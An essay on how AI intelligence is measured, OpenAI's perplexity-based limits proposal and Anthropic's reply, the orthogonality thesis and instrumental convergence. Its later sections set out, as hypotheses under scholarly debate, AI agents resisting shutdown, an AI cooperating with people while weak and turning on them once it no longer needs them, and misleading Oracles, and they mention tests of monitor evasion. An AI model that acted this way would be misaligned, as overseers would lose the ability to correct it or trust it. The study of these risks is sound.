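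Suppose a dial has 1,024 settings, from coldest to hottest. Ann wants the room as hot as possible and Ben wants it as cold as possible. If Ann controls the dial, she turns it all the way up and scores 10 bits. If Ben controls it, he turns it all the way down and also scores 10 bits. They have equal power but produce opposite results. Judged by Ben's preferences, Ann's outcome is the worst of the 1,024, so every outcome is at least as good and her score is 0 bits.

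Of the formal measures, this one comes closest to the skill at achieving goals that worries AI safety writers. A high score means that the agent left little to chance, but whether the outcome is good for others depends on the agent's goals. The measure doesn't capture breadth. Stockfish would score very highly on the outcomes of a chess game, and its inability to do anything else wouldn't lower its score. Yudkowsky added breadth separately, with the word "cross-domain".

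A single result proves little under this measure, because a person who wins a lottery at odds of one in 14 million has reached an outcome worth nearly 24 bits without any skill. An observer needs to see the agent succeed repeatedly, preferably from different starting points. The ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Ann gets 10 bits for the best of 1,024 settings whether it makes her far more comfortable than the average one or barely more comfortable. The number of bits also depends on how finely the observer divides up the outcomes, and real-world outcomes aren't already divided the way Ann's settings are.

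An observer can also cheat by choosing the agent's preferences after the event. A rock that rolls to the bottom of a valley scores very highly if the observer decides that it "wanted" to end up on that exact spot. To avoid this, the observer needs independent evidence of what the agent prefers. For Stockfish, the rules of chess and the program's design provide that evidence. A language model, which learns its behaviour from text and further training, is a much harder case because the dispute is often about what it prefers, or whether it prefers anything.

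### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself may beat a person who has played fifty, but Chollet thinks this shows very little about which is more intelligent. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skill.

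Chollet's full formula is long. Without its weights and averages over possible training courses, the contribution of each task is roughly:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A system must first reach a required level of skill at the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't already contain, so a task that only repeats the training material adds almost nothing to the score. Suppose two systems learn the same new game to the same standard, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. If the difficulty is 1, dividing it by the sum of knowledge and experience gives the faster learner a score of 1/20 and the slower one 1/1000. By this measure, the faster learner is fifty times as intelligent at this task, although both now play equally well.

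The formula then accounts for breadth by averaging over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet thought the range should consist of tasks that humans can do, because he didn't believe a test could be universal. Proficiency matters only up to the required standard. Whoever sets the tasks also sets the goals, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet borrowed his units from the same theory of description length, so nobody can calculate a system's exact score.

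Chollet therefore published a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea that objects hold together. Chollet hoped this would let humans and machines start with the same prior knowledge, and he gave each puzzle its own rule so that practice on old ones would be of limited use.

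Language models did poorly on the test for five years. In December 2024 Chollet reported that a preview version of OpenAI's model o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained that version on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but unlike Chollet's formula, a percentage score doesn't penalize a system for practice.

Models improved faster on later versions of the test. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that o3 scored 3% on a harder set of grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the aim. People could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize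 results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It achieved the 100% on a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

These results rule out the view that current AI can only repeat what it has memorised. They are weaker evidence that AI systems now learn as efficiently as people do, because nobody has calculated the denominator of Chollet's formula for a model that has read a large part of the internet. The gap between 100% and 70.3% shows the difficulty. If the adapted set-up builds in some knowledge of how to play, that knowledge would lower the system's score under Chollet's formula, but it isn't obvious by how much.

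Efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure when assessing danger. A system that needs a thousand times as much practice as a human to learn to break into computers is a poor learner by Chollet's standard, but it can still break into computers if its developers give it that much practice.

### Scoring a prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares assign two functions to intelligence, prediction and steering, and prediction is much easier to score. The usual method is the logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952. A forecaster gives a probability to each possible outcome, and the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. A perfect forecast, with probability 1 on the right outcome, scores 0, and all others score below 0.

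The method rewards forecasters for being honest about their uncertainty. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.8. A forecaster who reports 0.8 scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, on wet days and ln 0.2, or −1.61, on dry days, for an average of about −0.50. A forecaster who reports 0.99 scores slightly better on wet days, with −0.01, but gets −4.61 on dry days, for an average of about −0.93. Reporting 0.5 every day would do better than that, with an average of −0.69. If the scorer only counted how often each forecaster named the more likely outcome, the 0.8 and 0.99 forecasters would tie.

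Developers score language models in the same way. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each token in a text and average the results. A lower average means better predictions. This average is called the log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, or the pretraining loss if the model has completed only its first stage of training.

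Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/4, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as picking each word uniformly at random from four options. A model that gives three correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4.

Perplexity also measures compression, because a model that predicts text better can encode it in fewer bits. A model with a perplexity of 4 needs an average of 2 bits per word, enough to pick out one option in four, so it could compress a 10,000-word file to about 20,000 bits.

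Perplexity has a known flaw even as a measure of prediction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the better (lower) perplexity, because a more confident model has to be more accurate by a large enough margin to score better. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.999. Its perplexity is about 2.0, hardly better than guessing. A model that is right only 80% of the time, and gives its chosen answers a probability of 0.8, has a perplexity of about 1.65.

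Perplexity can reflect breadth if the text covers many subjects, though whoever chooses the text determines how much each subject counts. The only goal it involves is predicting well. Good predictors tend to agree about the facts however much their aims differ, so low perplexity does not indicate what a system would try to do.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using this measure as a basis for limits on AI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) argues that most modern AI techniques merely harness intelligence produced by the much simpler process of training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. It concludes that anyone who wants to understand AI progress should follow progress in compression.

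Pachocki published figures for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, which companies normally keep secret. All the models were scored on the same text from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

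Under the proposal, companies would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. Pachocki calls perplexity a possible "shared benchmark for general intelligence" and expects new transformative capabilities, though he doesn't know which, when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. Eight days later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

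A log-perplexity of 0.70 means that a model assigns the correct next token a probability of about 50% on average (geometric mean). OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, has a log-perplexity of about 0.90, or 41%. The size of the increase from 41% to 50% doesn't show what a model at 50% will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of log-perplexity.

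*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties with perplexity that Pachocki acknowledged. Figures from different companies are hard to compare, perplexity is only distantly related to tests that a company could act on, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Models are hard to compare partly because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model treats "unhappiness" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, while another company's model splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word the same probability, since 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 is 1/8, but the perplexity per token is 8 for the first and 2 for the second. Davidmanheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026)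 that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing perplexity per token would make them appear much closer to any fixed limit. Researchers can correct for this by scoring models per character or per word, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare one set of texts for all companies.

Companies could also cheat. A model that never uses the letter Z gives a probability of zero to every token that contains one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity is infinite and it would comply with any limit, yet it could be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues, who give this example, think auditors would catch such a crude trick but might miss subtler ones. In some cases it wouldn't be clear what counts as a trick. For example, a company might have honest reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once,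 which could worsen its score for predicting the next token.

They still support the proposal. They worry more that companies under a limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so that capabilities would jump if someone stole the methods or a company broke the agreement.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. The main difficulty he raises is that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results such as working code or a correct solution to a scientific problem.

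Kaplan makes the point with OpenAI's own loss figures. He set them beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
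| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores lower than o1 and o3. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

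Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to put a lower bound on its capabilities but no upper bound. He also expects a limit on loss alone to change companies' behavior by giving them a reason to train smaller models and then rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the numbers.

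Faisal's article overstates the two scientists' disagreement by presenting this as a verdict that OpenAI's plan wouldn't work. Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". They disagree about how far limits can rely on perplexity.

### Can prediction stand in for the ability to act?

Kaplan's comparison covers only a handful of models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of each model's base model on recent text, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a finished model's capability score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity.

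The two together account for 90% of the variation in scores. But among models with equal perplexity, later ones still scored higher, by 6.9 points per year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the usual rate of progress would have continued if perplexity had stayed constant (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same is true at the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume this, since companies under a cap would put all their effort into the methods it did not restrict.

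OpenAI's history suggests that the share can be even larger. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity despite being released almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. The evidence is limited because OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its curve is partly an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Ord has also objected that the text is all code, which recent models train on more heavily, but in Ivanov's data, code and ordinary web pages gave similar results.

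Reinforcement learning may produce these gains by teaching a model new abilities, or by getting it to use abilities it already acquired in pretraining. The text that models learn from is full of people planning, fixing mistakes and arguing, and a model may have to represent much of how people do these things to predict the text well. Raschka takes roughly the second view, that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge. If this is right, perplexity is a better guide to a model's potential than the table of scores suggests. It would still be a poor guide to what the model can do today, and nobody could tell in advance how much potential a given loss represents.

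Anyone setting limits faces the same practical problem under either reading. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more intelligent systems despite a cap on perplexity.

Perplexity also doesn't measure what goal a model pursues. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Two companies could start from the same pretrained model, with the same pretraining loss, and one could train it to defend computer networks while the other trained it to break into them.

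## Why skill at reaching goals does not settle which goals

Developers can train the same language model for opposite purposes, and the orthogonality thesis extends this point to minds in general, including minds far more intelligent than ours. The arguments for and against the thesis are mostly philosophical. They can show that a combination of intelligence and goal is possible, or that a supposed guarantee of good behaviour is flawed, but not how often real systems will end up with bad goals.

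### What the thesis claims

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi for ever and making as many paperclips as possible.

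The words "in principle" make this a claim about which agents could exist. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent the goal of their choice. Bostrom also thinks that an AI that cares only about digits of pi is probably easier to build than one with human values, but the thesis could be true even if he is wrong about that.

Some critics criticize the thesis as if it were a claim about likelihood. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls stories about paperclip-making AIs "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas evolution shaped the two together. This may be a good reason to expect few evolved minds to have absurd goals, which is consistent with the thesis.

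The words "more or less" allow exceptions. Müller and Cannon read these exceptions as paradoxical goals rather than ethical limits, and Bostrom's own examples fit this reading. A very simple mind can't hold a very complex goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He defends the thesis for all other goals. These exclusions don't remove the worry about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, because that goal is simple and doesn't refer to the AI's intelligence.

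### Agents that rewrite their goals

Game theory provides another exception to the usual rule that an agent has a reason to keep its final goal. A paperclip maker considering a switch to thumbtacks will judge the switch by how many paperclips would result, and switching would usually result in fewer. But other agents may treat it differently because of its goals, in which case changing its goal can lead to more paperclips.

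*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a machine that wants help from Alice. Suppose her help is worth 10 to the machine, and it promises her a reward that is worth 3 to it. Once she has helped, the machine does better by keeping the reward. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't help and the machine gets nothing. Now suppose the machine can rewrite its goals, in a way that Alice can check, so that it loses 5 if it breaks a promise. Alice can now trust it, so she helps, the machine gives her the reward, and it ends up with 7 by the standard of its old goals.

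A less intelligent machine might not have thought of this, so the machine's goals here depend partly on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues reject a strong form of the thesis, that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, but accept a weak form, that nearly any pairing is possible in some environment. They expect fierce competitors of similar power to give up almost all of their original goals for ones that help them survive, and so to end up much alike.

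An agent far more powerful than everyone around it has no such reason to change its goals, and Miller and colleagues think the full thesis applies to it. People who worry about superintelligence usually have this kind of machine in mind. The exception might still help if the machine depended on humans while it was weaker, changed its goals to win their trust and kept the new goals afterwards. This would require people to see, at least partly, what its goals really were.

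### One search, many goals

Bostrom's main argument for the thesis is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. A navigation app, for example, searches a map for the route with the lowest score, usually travel time. If a programmer replaces travel time with petrol used or hills climbed, the same search finds a different route just as efficiently. A faster search or a more accurate map will produce better routes by whichever score the app uses, but won't change the score.

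Armstrong points out that the thesis is trivially true of any AI with this design, because a programmer can swap one goal for another. But neural networks and human brains have no separate part that contains the goal. Today's language models are neural networks, so the navigation app doesn't show whether the thesis holds for the systems that matter most.

Armstrong's defence therefore starts with what could exist in theory. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, pursues whatever reward it receives, and a designer can tie that reward to almost any measurable goal. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking it to design an agent that would pursue the same goal and could run on a real computer. If AIXI can do this, an efficient agent with that goal can exist.

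Anyone who denies the thesis must think that this would fail for some goals, and that a highly motivated human society with a million years and vast resources couldn't build an efficient agent with such a goal, or even pursue the goal effectively itself. Armstrong finds the last claim especially hard to square with human nature, and he has a point, since people with enough motivation have organised themselves around all sorts of goals.

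He then considers AIs that people could build. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a designer could go further by copying the relationship between a gunman and a hostage. A hostage with a gun to their head will put all their intelligence into the gunman's goal. Similarly, one part of an AI could check progress towards a goal and threaten to erase the rest, which would do the thinking because it wanted to survive.

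Superintelligent AI is the hardest case, since such systems might all converge on a few goals, whatever goals they started with. Armstrong replies that their designers would try to prevent this if they saw it coming, and that convergence requires nearly all of those designers to fail. He also imagines an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions. Anyone who had one could connect it to an ordinary AI with any goal. The ordinary AI would ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal, so the pair would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal.

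The Oracle argument is less secure than the others. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence doesn't determine goals, but they doubt that anyone can build a superintelligence that only predicts. An Oracle with aims of its own might give misleading answers. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for AIs that people could build, not to have proved it. He concludes that designers can't rely on high intelligence to produce good goals, so they have to work on the goals directly.

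### Why better forecasts don't lead to shared aims

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose engineers train several AIs to predict what a webcam pointed at the sky will show next. Any AI that becomes good at this will expect blue, grey or black and never plaid, whatever technology it uses. Good predictors end up agreeing because their predictions are all checked against the same sky.

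Two agents can be equally skilled at reaching goals and want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two generals on opposite sides of a war. Suppose both think there is a 90% chance that a river will flood by Thursday. The attacker hurries to get his army across on Wednesday, and the defender tries to delay him until Friday. Better weather forecasts would bring their estimates closer to the truth and to each other, but the generals would still disagree about who should win.

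The formal version of this argument uses the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which starts with conditions that make an agent's preferences consistent. For instance, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. An agent that meets all the conditions acts as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The conditions restrict how preferences fit together but not what they are for, so both generals could satisfy them.

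Yudkowsky and Soares infer that making an AI more powerful can correct its predictions without correcting its aims. More data and computing power may automatically fix an AI's mistaken prediction about the colour of the sky, but if the AI is pursuing a goal its designers didn't want, the same improvements may just help it reach that goal sooner.

The theorem gives this argument only limited support. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no finite mind meets its conditions perfectly, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of the idea that enough optimisation would make any agent meet them. Although the theorem does not determine an agent's goals, whatever teaches a system to predict well during training could also push it towards certain goals. The argument also assumes that learning a fact would never change an agent's goals, but some philosophers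 think that learning moral facts would.

### Could knowing what is right be enough?

Suppose that there are moral facts, that an intelligent enough agent could discover them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then know that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and be motivated not to do it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his case that a paperclip maker would keep its goal.

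The objection needs both moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate. If realism is true but internalism is false, a machine could know what is right and not care, just as someone can know the rules of cricket and have no wish to play. If internalism is true but realism is false, the machine's moral judgements will motivate it, but there are no moral facts to keep them from being terrible, and it might sincerely judge that paperclips matter more than people.

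Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower, though the combination is still too common to dismiss.

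*Against Coercion* (2026) gives a recent version of the objection: if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. But the paper also observes that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that praise and blame depend on this. If moral agents can do what they know is wrong, being a moral agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

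David Hume would have rejected the objection's second step. He held that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, never move anyone to act without a desire. Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis doesn't need it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

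Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from being fully rational. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man could still be a brilliant planner, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. In the same way, a system might lack whatever it takes to grasp moral facts fully and still be very good at achieving its goals.

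Dung argues that the objection fails even if internalism is true in its strongest form. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice, but feel no motivation to follow it. Internalists usually allow that such people could exist, but say that these people aren't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they use words like "ought" without fully meaning them. An internalist could say the same about a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, a reply Dung calls "not comforting".

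Someone who accepts the objection could answer that this machine lacks real moral knowledge, so it isn't better than humans in every domain and doesn't count as a superintelligence. But changing what we call the machine wouldn't make people any safer if it kept its other abilities. Its lack of moral knowledge would make them safer only if it needed that knowledge for those other abilities too.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, systems that come to understand the world very well will also tend to develop moral abilities. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from wanting to act on it. To refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that a system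 can't have or learn certain abilities without certain final goals.

Dung thinks current methods suggest that skill at reaching goals does not settle which goals a system has, since engineers can train a system to pursue almost any score they choose, including a badly chosen one. He leaves open whether this will hold for systems that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. For AI risk, this question seems more useful than the dispute about moral facts, because experiments could help answer it.

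Even if the Tall Order were true, it might not save us. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the objectively true morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace us with something that produces it more efficiently. Häggström also describes a middle position, which Armstrong suggested to him, in which superintelligent systems converge on one of several possible final goals. Designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they could still try to start a system near one of the better goals.

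### Why different goals can lead to the same means

Even if intelligence doesn't determine an agent's final goal, Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that we can predict some of what an unfamiliar superintelligence would do, because a few things are useful for almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Miller and colleagues compare it to guessing what a random stranger wants. You may know nothing about her ambitions, but she probably values health and money, because both help with most ambitions.

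Bostrom lists subgoals that would help an agent reach many different final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, improving its own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A machine that calculates digits of pi and one that searches for cancer drugs have different final goals, but both would make more progress with more computers and electricity.

A modest goal can still lead an agent to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can always become more certain that it has succeeded by counting them again, and it can use more resources to check more carefully. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop unless checking has some drawback or it has something better to do. Bostrom accepts that in other situations acquiring more resources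 may not be worthwhile, for example when the agent lacks efficient technology or faces rivals as powerful as itself.

Philosophers disagree about some items on the list. Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires and leave less to chance. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

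A simple calculation shows why more options are useful to an agent whose goal nobody knows. Suppose one door leads only to outcome A, and another leads to a room where the agent can choose B or C. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the chance that the favourite is behind the second door is two in three. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, the chance is 99%. In 2021, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues used a more sophisticated version of this reasoning to argue that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down, because shutdown leaves it with only one outcome.

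Tarsney proves several results of this kind and concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth. But in many real choices, neither option gives the agent more power in every respect. An agent that would be happy with almost anything will want the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is very hard to please will want the power to bring about a few rare successes. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't predict its choice. The choice is easier to predict when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. Even then, an agent might decline if the attempt required giving up too much or if its prospects were already very good.

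### From useful to dangerous

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the counting arguments prove much less than they seem to. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large collection of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. With enough states in Dreamland, the same reasoning implies that most goals favour going there. A sensible agent would presumably treat these states as one because they are so similar. But then the number of states an option leads to doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do, so the argument about shutdown has the same problem.

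Thorstad also separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

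This is a good reply to anyone who thinks instrumental convergence alone proves that AI will be catastrophic. But Thorstad is restrained by the other things he values, not by a lack of skill at robbing banks. An AI that cared enough about people would be restrained in the same way, and the orthogonality thesis implies only that intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI will care. So the danger depends on which values developers manage to give their systems, and neither thesis can settle that.

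If a system's final goal leaves out something that people care about, the omission matters more as the system becomes more proficient. A weak system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will use the computer it has. Bostrom expects a more intelligent one to be more likely to notice that more computers would help, and it would be better at getting them. It could come into conflict with people who need the same electricity, even though its goal hadn't changed. While it depended on those people, cooperating with them might be the best way to get more digits, and they might reasonably conclude that it meant well. Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them.

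## Whether the argument for AI risk uses the word in two senses

A machine that took over the world's computers to calculate digits of pi would have to be clever enough to outwit people, yet never decide that something else was more worth doing. Müller and Cannon suspect that writers on AI risk can describe such a machine only by using the word "intelligence" in two senses. Switching senses can make a bad argument look sound. Banks lend money and the Thames has two banks, but it doesn't follow that the Thames lends money, because "bank" has a different meaning in each statement.

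Checking whether an argument uses "intelligence" in two senses can show whether its conclusion follows from its premises, but not what a real AI system would do.

### What Müller and Cannon claim

Müller and Cannon think both premises of the standard argument are true when read charitably, but that this requires reading "intelligence" in a different sense in each.

Müller and Cannon think the premise about control requires "intelligence" to mean general intelligence of the human kind, but more of it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence uses the same sense and excludes narrow systems such as Stockfish.

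The premise about goals is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think it needs only an agent with instrumental intelligence, which can find ways to reach a given goal but doesn't reflect on the goal itself. They cite Bostrom's remark that he uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental reasoning, and they trace this meaning to decision theory, which takes an agent's utilities as given. They also quote the philosopher O. B. Vassend's remark that the literature seems to have neglected even the possibility of an agent updating its utilities, although nothing in the formal theory forbids it.

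At least one defender of the thesis, Armstrong, also used "intelligence" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. He wrote that the word has too many connotations and that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term. He kept the established vocabulary but treated "superintelligence" as a synonym for extreme efficiency.

When the two senses are distinguished, premise 1 is that people may well build AI with superhuman general intelligence and would be unable to control it. Premise 2 is that any level of instrumental intelligence is compatible with any goal. The conclusion that superintelligent AI endangers humanity no longer follows, because the two premises are about different kinds of machine.

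One could reply that a generally intelligent agent is also good at finding means to ends, so premise 2 must cover it too. Müller and Cannon accept that general intelligence plausibly contains instrumental intelligence, but they say the argument still fails, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only a part of general intelligence. For example, a pianist's finger speed can go with any taste in music, but it doesn't follow that musicianship can, since that also includes a trained ear, and training the ear may change what the pianist likes to hear. Likewise, if general intelligence includes something that affects an agent's goals, a thesis about instrumental intelligence alone won't show it.

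The logic is right, but it damages the argument for AI risk only if general intelligence includes something like the trained ear. Müller and Cannon suggest that this is the ability to reflect on goals.

### General intelligence in both premises

The argument would be valid again if both premises were about general intelligence, but Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis would then be hard to believe. When two of our goals conflict, we often think about which matters more, and we sometimes give up a goal because we decide it is wrong. Müller and Cannon say even a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and revise it. They expect a machine with much greater cognitive abilities could do the same.

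They consider four ways a defender of the thesis might resist:

- Intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals.
- They can, but they wouldn't.
- They would reflect, but never revise a goal as a result.
- They would revise their goals, but not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon reject all four because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals. But the fact that humans sometimes do this is weak evidence against a thesis about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. When Cannon presented the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that human goals already vary enormously, and gave Andrew Wiles's pursuit of Fermat's Last Theorem and Adolf Hitler's plans for mass murder as examples. Both men had general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense, and both kept their goals long enough to act on them. Neither man's goal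 was as odd as making paperclips, but a goal can be dangerous without being that odd.

### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

The other way to make the argument valid is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. Müller and Cannon grant that an instrumental superintelligence could exist, and they think narrow examples already do. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero play their games better than any human, but neither endangers humanity. A chess program has no information about its own workings or what the pieces look like, so Müller and Cannon ask how it could ever act outside the game.

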